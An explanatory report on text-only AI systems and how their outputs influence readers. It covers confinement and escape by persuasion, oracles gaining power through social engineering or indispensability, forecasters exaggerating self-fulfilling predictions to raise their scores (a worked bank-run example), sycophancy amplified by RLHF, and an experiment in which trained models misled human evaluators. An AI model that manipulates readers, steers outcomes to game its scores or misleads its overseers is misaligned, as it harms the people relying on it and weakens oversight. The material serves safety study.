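# AI systems that only produce text, and how they can influence the people who read them

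## What an output-only system is, and why being read is a way of acting

An output-only system is an AI system that can act on the world only by producing text. It has no robot arm, email account or control over other machines, but people or programs may read what it writes. Such systems have long interested AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI from causing harm. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes the hope that a system that only reports its estimates and has no goals of its own will not develop the drive to reshape the world that makes goal-directed systems dangerous. But readers act on what they read, so the text still affects the world.

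The text can take several forms. A log is a running record of what a system computes or detects, usually addressed to nobody. A forecast gives the probability of a future event. An answer responds to a question, and researchers call a system that gives answers an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". An essay argues for a conclusion, and a system that writes essays about what is true or what should be done is an automated philosopher.

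These forms overlap. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, lists predictors as one kind of oracle. Predictors take in a body of data and return a probability distribution over future data. But a predictor can also produce output without being asked, as when a system posts a flood forecast every morning.

Some output-only systems are also observed-only, meaning that people read their output but send nothing back. One example is a system that writes a log for engineers to read through a one-way link. An oracle in ordinary use is not observed-only, because every question gives it information, and a follow-up question reveals a good deal about how the reader received the previous answer.

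The effect of the text also depends on who or what receives it. If a program executes whatever the system writes, with no person in between, the text works as a command, and the label "output-only" is little reassurance.

### From a text to an act

An output-only system might have no network access and write one essay a night on medical ethics. Each morning a few doctors and administrators at a hospital read the essay on a screen, and nobody types anything back. Most of the essays are forgettable, but one contains a convincing argument that the hospital should stop treating patients over 80. The readers look for the mistake in the argument and do not find it.

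At this point nothing has happened to any patient. For harm to follow, the system must write, someone must read, the reader's belief must change, and someone must act on the new belief, perhaps by drafting a new admissions policy. People carry out every step after the writing, and any of them could break the sequence. The essay may go unread, the reader may be unconvinced, or the colleague who has to sign the policy may refuse.

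At least one real case followed this path from start to finish. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, recounts how Google asked the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 to check whether LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, used discriminatory language. While talking with the model, Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient. A supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave, and Lemoine took it to the public. Google had not meant the model to convince anyone of this, and leading philosophers of mind doubted that it was true. Yet LaMDA could affect Lemoine, or anything else, only through words. Unlike the hospital system, it could hold long conversations, and a single case doesn't show how often such things happen.

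In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conclude that a question-answering language model in contact with a lasting world is an agent. Its action space, the set of things it can do, consists of text. It has less control and a narrower channel than a robot, but it still acts. Heitzig makes the same observation about forecasts, noting that a forecast people read and act on helps cause the events it is about. Heitzig does not consider this a fault, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by what it tells them.

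The hospital could make itself safe from the essays by never letting them influence a decision, but then it would have no reason to keep running the system.

### What leaks out and what leaks in

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this dilemma into a general argument about confinement, first in a 2009 talk and then at length in 2010. He was writing about the singularity, the runaway growth in intelligence that might follow once machines can design better machines, and how people might keep control of it.

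A sensible precaution would be to build powerful AI systems inside a simulated world, where they can act freely without affecting anything outside. Developers could then watch them in many environments before deciding whether to give any of them wider access. Ideally, nothing would escape from the simulation. Chalmers called this ideal the leakproof singularity and argued that it is impossible, or at least pointless. A system that has no effect on people is of no use or interest to them. They must at least be able to observe it, and as soon as they do, information passes from its world into theirs and affects them.

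So far this is nearly a matter of definition. It is true of a thermometer, and it assumes nothing about how clever the system is or whether it has goals. The danger depends on a further premise, that people control how much access the system has. The creators of a simulated world will presumably have some way of giving a system inside it more access, such as an internet connection, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on doing so. Whatever influences the creators therefore influences whether the system gets that access. A system that could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure and the poverty it would end. Chalmers thought persuading them would be straightforward for a system far beyond human intelligence, because it could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released.

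Cutting off conversation does not fix this. A system that has read human texts can model much of human psychology without talking to anyone, and could behave in whatever way would get its watchers to let it out. Keeping information about people away from the system therefore matters as much as keeping the system in. A blog report of the 2009 talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), records the maxims: build AI in simulated worlds, provide no exits, allow no external input, go slowly. According to that report, people must be able to see what happens inside the simulation, but the systems inside must not be able to tell how people react. Even this is not fully secure, because people designed the simulated world and its quirks may reveal something about them.

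The information that leaks in can be knowledge of people in general, such as what they value and which arguments they find hard to resist, or knowledge of how particular readers reacted to particular outputs. An observed-only arrangement blocks only the second kind. A language model has plenty of the first kind before it writes anything, because developers train it on human writing, and an automated philosopher could hardly do without it. The hospital system gets no replies from its readers, but a system that can write a good essay on medical ethics must have absorbed a great deal about how doctors and ethicists reason and what they find persuasive.

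Chalmers concluded that a virtual world cannot be perfectly sealed, and that a superintelligence that wanted to leave one almost certainly would. That prediction depends heavily on the system being far more intelligent than us and wanting to get out. Chalmers was more hopeful about the early stages. If developers provide no exits and avoid communicating with the systems, they can reasonably expect to observe them for at least an initial period without handing over control, and this is almost certainly safer than giving the same systems bodies. They could then loosen the restrictions gradually, starting with limited communication.

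### The oracle version

An oracle lacks part of this protection from the outset because its users talk to it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling such a system and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, by Armstrong, gives the reasoning more briefly. A system without physical manipulators can still use social engineering, which means getting people to do things by playing on their trust, hopes and weaknesses. In informal role-plays, people playing a confined AI have sometimes persuaded others to let them out.

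An oracle also has slower ways to gain influence than pleading for release. It could supply a brilliant piece of technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. It could also become so useful to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does. This second route takes only good answers over a long period, with no trickery, so it should worry even people who are confident that they could never be tricked.

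*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives reasons for still using a box. One reason is that a good physical box leaves social engineering as the only means of escape, while a system with access to a factory would have many others. Another is that designers can add further controls to the box, such as limiting the oracle to a short list of permitted answers.

A safe oracle should be much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each want different values built into an autonomous AI before they called it safe, but they could all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This is a good argument for an oracle that answers questions about bridge loads or protein structures, but a poor one for an automated philosopher. Those groups disagree on questions such as whether a hospital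 should ration care by age, so "answer accurately" doesn't give the designer a specification they would all accept.

### A rule that outsiders could check

A separate argument for text-only systems concerns enforcement, and it would hold even if text carried serious risks of its own. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (Steve Byrnes, 2019) responds to the common objection that safe oracles are beside the point because somebody will always profit from building an agent that acts faster and without asking. Byrnes argues that every safe design faces this problem, since people will always be tempted to try something more powerful and less safe. At some point society has to agree on a line and hold it, so it matters which line is easiest to hold. Byrnes proposes this one: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence,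 is a system with broadly human-level abilities.) Outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying compliance. A rule that permits agents as long as their impact on the world stays low would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to define "low" and every developer would have a reason to dispute the definition.

Byrnes added that a text-only system puts a technical barrier in the way of a rogue employee. To let an agent act without permission, the employee might only have to delete the code that makes it ask. An oracle would have to be rebuilt to some degree, though Byrnes was unsure how high this barrier would be.

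Byrnes posted the proposal with low confidence and did not claim that the rule would be easy to enforce or sufficient by itself. The proposal also assumed that someone had already built oracles that answer honestly and without manipulation. In 2022, Byrnes added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected the author's thinking.

Readers raised two objections to the rule. One commenter pointed out that a system that changes pixels also changes voltages in its own circuits, the electromagnetic field around the monitor and the firing of neurons in whoever is reading, so the bright line exists only in people's description of the system. Another thought the line was real but doubted that it would matter, since people who remain technically in the loop may make little difference in practice. That commenter added that in settings such as high-frequency trading, removing the human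 is itself an advantage because it allows a faster reaction.

The remark about neurons is correct, but an inspector doesn't need a distinction grounded in fundamental physics and can instead open the case and look for a network card. When a reader asked about a voice assistant that gives the weather and can also telephone a hospital, Byrnes readily classified it as an agent. But no inspector can check how an essay will affect the people who read it. The rule can establish that text is the only channel, but it doesn't restrict what the text says. Confidence in the text itself rests mostly on the assumption that oracles are honest.

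The worry that people will stop overseeing AI systems has held up better than the rule. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system could reach superhuman ability without being an agent in the usual sense, but they expect developers to move towards autonomous systems anyway because of the economic pressure to reduce human oversight.

### Where harmful text comes from

Quite different processes could have produced the essay about patients over 80, and its readers might see the same words in every case.

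In a case of misuse, someone asks the system for the harmful text. For example, an administrator who wants to cut costs requests the strongest possible argument for an age limit and leaves it where colleagues will find it. A text-only system often cannot tell who is asking, which makes it hard to prevent misuse by refusing harmful requests. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, illustrate the difficulty with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. It declined to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. But when the request came from someone who feared becoming the target of such behaviour, it listed patterns to watch for, with examples, which a bully could use just as well.

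Mattsson and colleagues then prove that in one setting the conflict is unavoidable. A defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and an AI gives advice that both can read. In almost every such game, finding the attacker's best strategy from scratch is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time, but anyone who already has the defender's best strategy can get the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. If the attacker can solve those equations and can also compute whatever the defender can, then public advice that always lets the defender find the best defence also always lets the attacker find the best attack.

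A smaller example in the same paper replaces computing power with information. Two players each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1, and split it if both find it or both miss. Without advice, each expects to win 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender expects 3/4. If it tells both players, each expects 1/2 again.

The result is limited to pure conflict, which Mattsson and colleagues chose because help and harm have exact definitions there. They also construct games in which revealing part of the information helps the defender without helping the attacker. But text that anybody may read is public advice in this sense. If an ethics committee can learn from an essay how to spot the weak points in arguments for age limits, an advocate of age limits can learn from the same essay which weak points to repair.

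Malfunction is harmful output that neither the developer nor the user wanted, whether or not the system pursues a goal. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, has a separate category for AI that does damage without being an agent. Its example is an oracle that predicts something that looks good but is bad. Milder malfunctions are familiar. According to *Artificial Influence*, the language model GPT-3, asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, replied that global warming is a hoax. On another occasion it defended the moon's environment on the ground that many unique plants and animals live there. No reader would believe the claim about the moon, but a whole committee might believe a wrong figure for survival rates after surgery at age 85 if it appeared halfway down a careful essay.

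Training can systematically favour unwanted outputs if a system learns to gain from its readers' reactions. If developers reward essays that readers rate as striking or convincing, training strengthens whatever produces those ratings, and an alarming conclusion with a clever defence may do better than a dull, correct one. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any malfunction. Genewein and colleagues point out that even an innocent goal such as making accurate predictions creates this kind of incentive, since an oracle could reduce its errors by steering users towards questions with more predictable answers.

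Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They aim to rule out a predictor with hidden goals of its own, and their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse by people. They reason that mistakes call for different treatment from hidden goals because honest mistakes are uncoordinated, so some will push readers one way and some another. The harms they are concerned with require many answers to be wrong in a coordinated way, which is unlikely unless something in training selects for it.

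These kinds of influence need different remedies. Refusing bad requests doesn't help with an essay that nobody requested. Fact-checking catches the false survival rate, but not an argument that training has shaped to please. If a system gains from readers' reactions, designers can try to remove that gain, for instance by rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

### Persuasion and manipulation

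Persuasion changes someone's belief or intention by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation changes it by bypassing the person's judgement, either through deception or by exploiting a weakness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, manipulation works without the target's full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents a tool for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, adds that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or uses emotional framing to get around deliberate thought.

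Studies use terms such as "persuasion" differently, which matters when comparing them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, and deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. *Artificial Influence* uses "persuasion" for any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. By that definition, LaMDA persuaded Lemoine. The definition doesn't settle whether LaMDA did so by giving reasons Lemoine could weigh or by playing on a human readiness to see minds behind fluent speech.

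Single sentences can be hard to classify too. Suppose the hospital essay opens with a six-year-old waiting for a bed occupied by a 91-year-old man. The child's need is a relevant reason, but the description of the child is also likely to move readers before they have considered how often two such patients compete for the same bed.

Even where the line is clear, it does not separate harmless text from harmful text. The essay might contain no false statement, hidden purpose or appeal to pity, and might set out every step so that any reader could check it. It would then count as persuasion in the strictest sense, but a hospital that followed it would still turn away patients it could have saved. The essay would contain nothing that a filter for deceit and emotional pressure is built to catch. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* sets aside, in a footnote, the question of when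 rational persuasion causes harm.

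## How a forecast can bring about the event it forecasts

A system can also influence people without giving them an argument. If a newspaper's AI announces an 80% chance that a bank will suffer a run, some readers will withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Researchers call it performative prediction when a forecast changes the chance of the event it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, traces the name to the term "performative utterance" in the philosophy of language, which means an utterance that performs an act, such as making a promise.

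When the system publishes a probability, readers react, and their reactions change the true probability of the event. Whoever runs the system then scores the forecast against an outcome that the forecast helped to bring about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions predictions of mortality, which affect how people use healthcare and so affect mortality. If the hospital system posted survival odds instead of essays each morning, a low number could lead doctors to hold back treatment, and the forecast would score well if the patient died.

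Some forecasts make themselves false, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear and drivers switch to it and fill it up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Their argument assumes only that small changes in the forecast cause small changes in the outcome. If the forecast is plotted along the bottom of a square and the resulting outcome up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal that rises from the bottom left corner, where the outcome equals the forecast.

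So an accurate public forecast exists, but there may be several, and a forecaster may have reasons to report something else.

### Scoring rules and fixed points

People usually score forecasts with a proper scoring rule. S(p, i) is the score that a forecast p earns when outcome i occurs, and S(p, q) is its average score when the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, which means that no forecast has a higher average score than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower average score.

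One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²), where pᵢ is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score, a rescaled version of it, is commonly used to train AI forecasters. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter language model trained with a reward of −(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The main experiments in *AlphaBet* (2026) use the same reward plus a term for correct formatting.

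The guarantee of honesty assumes that the true probabilities q do not depend on the forecast p. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption. They let q = f(p), where the forecaster knows f but its users do not. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is accurate once its own effect is counted. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on such forecasts in making decisions. However, a forecaster that maximises its score will choose the p that maximises S(p, f(p)), which may not be a fixed point.

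### The bank run, worked through

In their example, a newspaper's AI announces that a bank run has probability p, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The paper gives the function and its fixed points, but the scores below were calculated from that function for this report.

With two outcomes, the quadratic rule pays 1 − 2(1 − p)² if a run happens and 1 − 2p² if it does not. Weighting these by f(p) and 1 − f(p) gives an expected score of

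1 − 2p² + 2(2p − 1)f(p).

At a fixed point this simplifies to 1 − 2p(1 − p). Announcing 10% or 90% therefore earns 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, and announcing 60% earns 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

If the AI announces that a run is certain, the true probability of a run becomes f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946, and the expected score is 1 − 2 + 2 × 0.946 = 0.892. If it announces that there will be no run, the probability becomes f(0) = 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the expected score is 1 − 2 × 0.081 = 0.838.

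| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 94.6% | 92.6% | 0.862 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This overstates the danger by only 5.4 percentage points, so a reader who checked the AI's record over many such banks would find it fairly accurate. But the harm is much larger than the error, because the AI could have announced an equally self-consistent forecast of 10%, and its choice leaves the bank almost sure to fail.

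The 94.6% row shows how an honest correction lowers the AI's score. Once the AI has said that a run is certain, the true probability is 94.6%, and a proper scoring rule would ordinarily reward correcting the forecast to that number. But publishing the correction calms a few depositors, so the true probability drops to 92.6% and the score falls from 0.892 to 0.862.

The slope of the expected score is 4(f(p) − p) + 2(2p − 1)f′(p), where f′(p) is the rate at which the true probability rises with the forecast. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards making the event more certain, whether to happen or not to happen. At a fixed point the first term is zero, and the second is zero only if p is exactly one half or the forecast has no influence at that point. At the 90% fixed point the slope is about 1.02, so the forecaster can raise its expected score by forecasting slightly more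 than 90%.

### How far the best forecast strays

The bank-run function is invented, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If f comes from a suitably smooth random distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both a fixed point and the best-scoring forecast. The problem doesn't depend on having several fixed points either. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct worlds that dampen the forecaster's influence and have only one fixed point, but in which another forecast still scores higher.

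For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic rule, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most the maximum slope of f times the forecast's distance from one half, where f gives the true probability that results from each forecast. If raising the forecast by 10 points never moves the true probability by more than 2 points, the error cannot exceed 10 points. This bound is more reassuring for a forecaster with few readers than for one that a whole market watches, whose forecasts are likely to move the true probability more.

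For two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. Under such a rule, an error near a probability of 2/3 may be penalized exponentially more than the same error near 1/2, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this defect. A model trained this way might forecast badly wherever the penalties were small. It would also still score higher at some fixed points than at others, and the best forecast would be close to either the lowest or the highest fixed point, depending on the rule. In the bank example, that means roughly 10% or roughly 90%.

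With three or more outcomes, even this option is unavailable, because no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster has little influence, the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

In simulations of forecasters scored by the quadratic rule, with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear functions f, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities. The distance exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. Moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of about 0.1. The average distance to the fixed point was 0.152. These simulations are simplified, and nobody knows whether real readers respond in a similar way, but errors of this size would matter to a bank or an intensive care unit.

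In the "drift" model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), the true probability moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. A strictly proper scoring rule then rewards exaggeration unless the original probability is 0, one half or 1. For example, under Chan's formula with α = 0.2 and no audits, a forecaster whose honest answer is 70% scores best by announcing about 77%. Chan also adds a penalty for failed audits, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

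Chan proposes to stop paying the forecaster for how well its reports match outcomes. The forecaster instead receives a flat fee, minus an expected audit penalty that grows with the distance between its report and the original probability. Since the report affects only the penalty, the forecaster does best by reporting that probability. Its position resembles that of a salaried economist who could face a subpoena. Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm, and that the scheme assumes auditors can recognise a misreport, which they may be unable to do without knowing the true probability.

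Researchers also disagree about what counts as an honest forecast. Chan's rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probability before publication, while Oesterheld and colleagues want them to report the probability after it. In Chan's second model, extreme forecasts move the event's probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home on election day. In that model, publishing a forecast of 90% that was honest in Chan's sense lowers the true probability to about 64%, so Chan's rule would give full marks to a forecast that readers should not believe.

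Another solution is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast, so that the actual response no longer changes the answer. But the answers then influence which response people choose. Hudson gives an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision-maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under the first option and 25% under the second. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to the first option and scores about −0.69 under a logarithmic rule. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for the first option, the decision-maker takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster scores about −0.56. The false report is never tested because the decision-maker doesn't take the first option. Hudson proves that scoring two or more forecasters only on how far each one beats the others removes this gain, since an easier question helps the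 rivals equally. So far the experimental support comes from a toy environment.

### Which systems have the incentive

All these results concern a forecaster that maximises its expected score, taking its own influence into account. For a real system to behave this way, its choice of forecast must depend on the effects the forecast will have, either through an explicit model of its readers or through habits learned by trial and error. Selecting a system for the score it receives after publication directly rewards this behaviour.

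A language model trained on a fixed collection of past text lacks this direct incentive. When it predicts the next word of an old newspaper article, its prediction cannot change the word, which is already in the file. The same holds for a forecaster trained on questions that have already resolved, as in *AlphaBet*. For example, its outputs in training cannot affect whether a bank survived in 2019.

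Training on old data doesn't reward a model for using its influence, but it doesn't discourage this either, because a model that ignores its influence and one that takes it into account earn identical scores. They differ only after deployment. Hudson lists this as one way the behaviour could arise without being selected for, since a model trained only on historical data may begin to use its influence once it is deployed and knows that it has some. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy when it forecasts rising prices and sell when it forecasts falling ones, so either forecast can come true. Rubi and Johannes would like an oracle that entirely ignores such effects when it picks an answer, but they think one is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training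 method that makes it more likely. This is a judgement about how models generalise, and their post includes no experiment to test it.

Heitzig adds that multiple self-consistent answers are a problem even without a scoring incentive. Suppose a founder asks an oracle whether her start-up will succeed, and a forecast of either 10% or 90% would be accurate once announced. The oracle has to pick one, and whatever determines its choice also strongly affects whether the company succeeds. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance, so that it has nothing to choose.

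Selection can also come from outside the training run. Hudson's examples include economic competition and methods that train many models and keep the best performers. Suppose several companies sell bank-run forecasts, each from a model trained only on history, and newspapers renew their contracts with whichever company has the best published record. One model tends to announce 90% and another certainty. If the world resembles the bank-run function, the second model will average a score of 0.892 against the first's 0.82 and win the contracts, even though neither company trained its model to influence anyone.

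### What retraining changes

Developers usually end up retraining a model on new data, which the previous model may have influenced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a deployed predictor can lower its error either by learning, which means fitting the world as it currently is, or by steering, which means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict.

In the simplest version of plain retraining, each new forecast equals the true probability that the last one produced, so p becomes f(p), then f(f(p)), and so on. With the bank-run function, a forecast of 100% becomes 94.6%, then 92.6%, and settles towards 90%. A first forecast of 61% also climbs to 90%, while a first forecast of 59% sinks to 10%. A two-point difference at the start therefore determines whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail, even though the system never gains from exaggeration and ends up honest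 in the sense of Oesterheld and colleagues. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the new data never contradict the model.

Whether retraining also restores the incentive to steer depends on the training algorithm. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that ordinary gradient updates, which adjust the forecast towards the outcome that occurred, treat that outcome as given and tend towards fixed points. Policy gradients, a standard method in reinforcement learning, instead make an output more likely when a high reward follows it, even if the output earned that reward by influencing the event. A search over training settings that keeps whichever version scores best in live use has the same effect, even if each update looks harmless.

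*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live loop of this kind that runs every day. At 20:00 the system collects questions about the next day from a pool of 72 websites, and a language model searches the web and gives a probability for each question. At 20:30 the following day, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the rewards and uses them to update the model by reinforcement learning. The paper reports that successive rounds improved accuracy and calibration in three open models.

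Here the outcomes of forecast events feed back into training, but that doesn't yet produce a self-fulfilling forecast like the bank run. One sample question is about the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, which no forecast can change, and forecasts that stay on a research server can't influence the public. The scoring also helps prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. The system can sample several forecasts for one question and score them all against the same outcome. An update that compares only those forecasts can't favour one for having changed the event, since any change affects the outcome used to score all of them, but an update that also compares rewards across questions could. These details would matter a great deal if someone published such a system's forecasts on subjects that people can affect.

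A related loop arises when text written by language models is used to train their successors. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the case in which a share λ of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real text from an unchanging source. Under ideal training, the gap between the model and the real text shrinks by a factor of λ each round. Even when 90% of the text is machine-written, the gap falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. It stays the same only if all the text comes from the model.

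Hardt's result counts against the fear that any feedback must lead to runaway influence, but it assumes that the real text stays the same. If doctors read an automated philosopher's essays and then write their own guidelines and articles, their text counts as human but carries the essays' influence into the next training set. The real text would then change, and this version of the proof would no longer apply.

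Developers can also try to break the loop. A counterfactual oracle earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer. Bengio and colleagues' approach is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of published outputs never feed back into what the system learns.

### Evidence from systems in use

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback loops, says that performative prediction occurs whenever a model's predictions concern people. That may be right, but few studies have measured how large the effect is.

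*Performative Power* (2022) draws on earlier research into search advertisements, which found that showing an ad in the first slot instead of the second adds 0.0048 clicks per viewing, a 21% rise from about 0.023. A platform that ranks ads by predicted clicks can therefore help bring about the clicks it predicts. However, the figure measures the effect of position on a page, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to a stated probability.

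Forecasts about individuals are harder to study because the people who receive alarming forecasts already differ from those who don't. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a test of an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin. The researchers treated the system's prediction as a possible cause of the outcome, alongside the facts about each pupil. If the warnings worked, a high predicted risk should itself have made dropping out less likely. Such a test needs records of every forecast, and it works best when the forecasts contain some randomness. If a forecast follows smoothly and exactly from the facts about a pupil, researchers may be unable to separate the forecast's effect from the effect of those facts.

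Recent papers offer more methods and warnings than measurements. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect when predictions change outcomes. For example, a lender may refuse a loan to an applicant it expects to go bankrupt, and the refusal makes bankruptcy more likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) looks at prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as public forecasts. Automated trading and summary tools already read these prices and pass them on, which could make many people react in the same way at once and leave less time for corrections. But the paper describes the evidence on this amplification as limited and its own strongest claims as speculative.

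## How readers' reactions in training shape what a system writes

Developers can't score an essay on medical ethics against a later event, as they can a forecast, so to get better essays they usually ask people which ones are good. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes several responses to the same request, and people rate them or pick the better of two. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and use it to rate far more text than people could read. They then adjust the first model so that text with high predicted ratings becomes more likely.

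A rating measures how a reader reacted to the text, so training on ratings can reward persuasion even though nobody asks for it. Bengio and colleagues point out that RLHF explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people who evaluate them. If raters can't tell whether a claim is true, they will rate a false claim they believe as highly as a true one, and higher than a true one they doubt.

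This also limits how much protection an observed-only arrangement gives. If developers trained the hospital's essay-writing system on ratings, thousands of earlier readers' reactions have already shaped how it writes.

### How a slight preference grows

Small biases in the ratings can have large effects. If raters prefer text A to text B with probability P, the usual reward model learns a difference in reward of ln(P / (1 − P)). Training then maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of writing A instead of B are the original odds multiplied by (P / (1 − P)) to the power 1/β.

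Suppose a user's question contains a mistaken belief, and the model can either agree with it or correct it. Before training, the model agrees 20% of the time. The raters don't know the subject and prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to about 14 to 1, so the model agrees about 94% of the time. If the raters had looked up the facts and preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the same training would have cut agreement from 20% to less than 0.5%.

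These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum. Still, they show that raters needn't be very good for training to improve accuracy, but they do need to beat chance on comparisons where the true answer and the appealing answer differ.

Researchers call the tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data tilt the reward towards agreement, which then shifts the model's behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of comparisons collected by Anthropic, which found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs.

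### An experiment with hurried readers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a contest problem. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

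For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on this kind of question. The other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models. For the programming task, where problems had an average of 34 tests each, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest. They chose this rule because their human evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

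They then hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
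|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. For the first row, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8, compared with the 9.4 gain in approval. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. Their effort hadn't dropped, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs afterward (558 seconds, up from 540).

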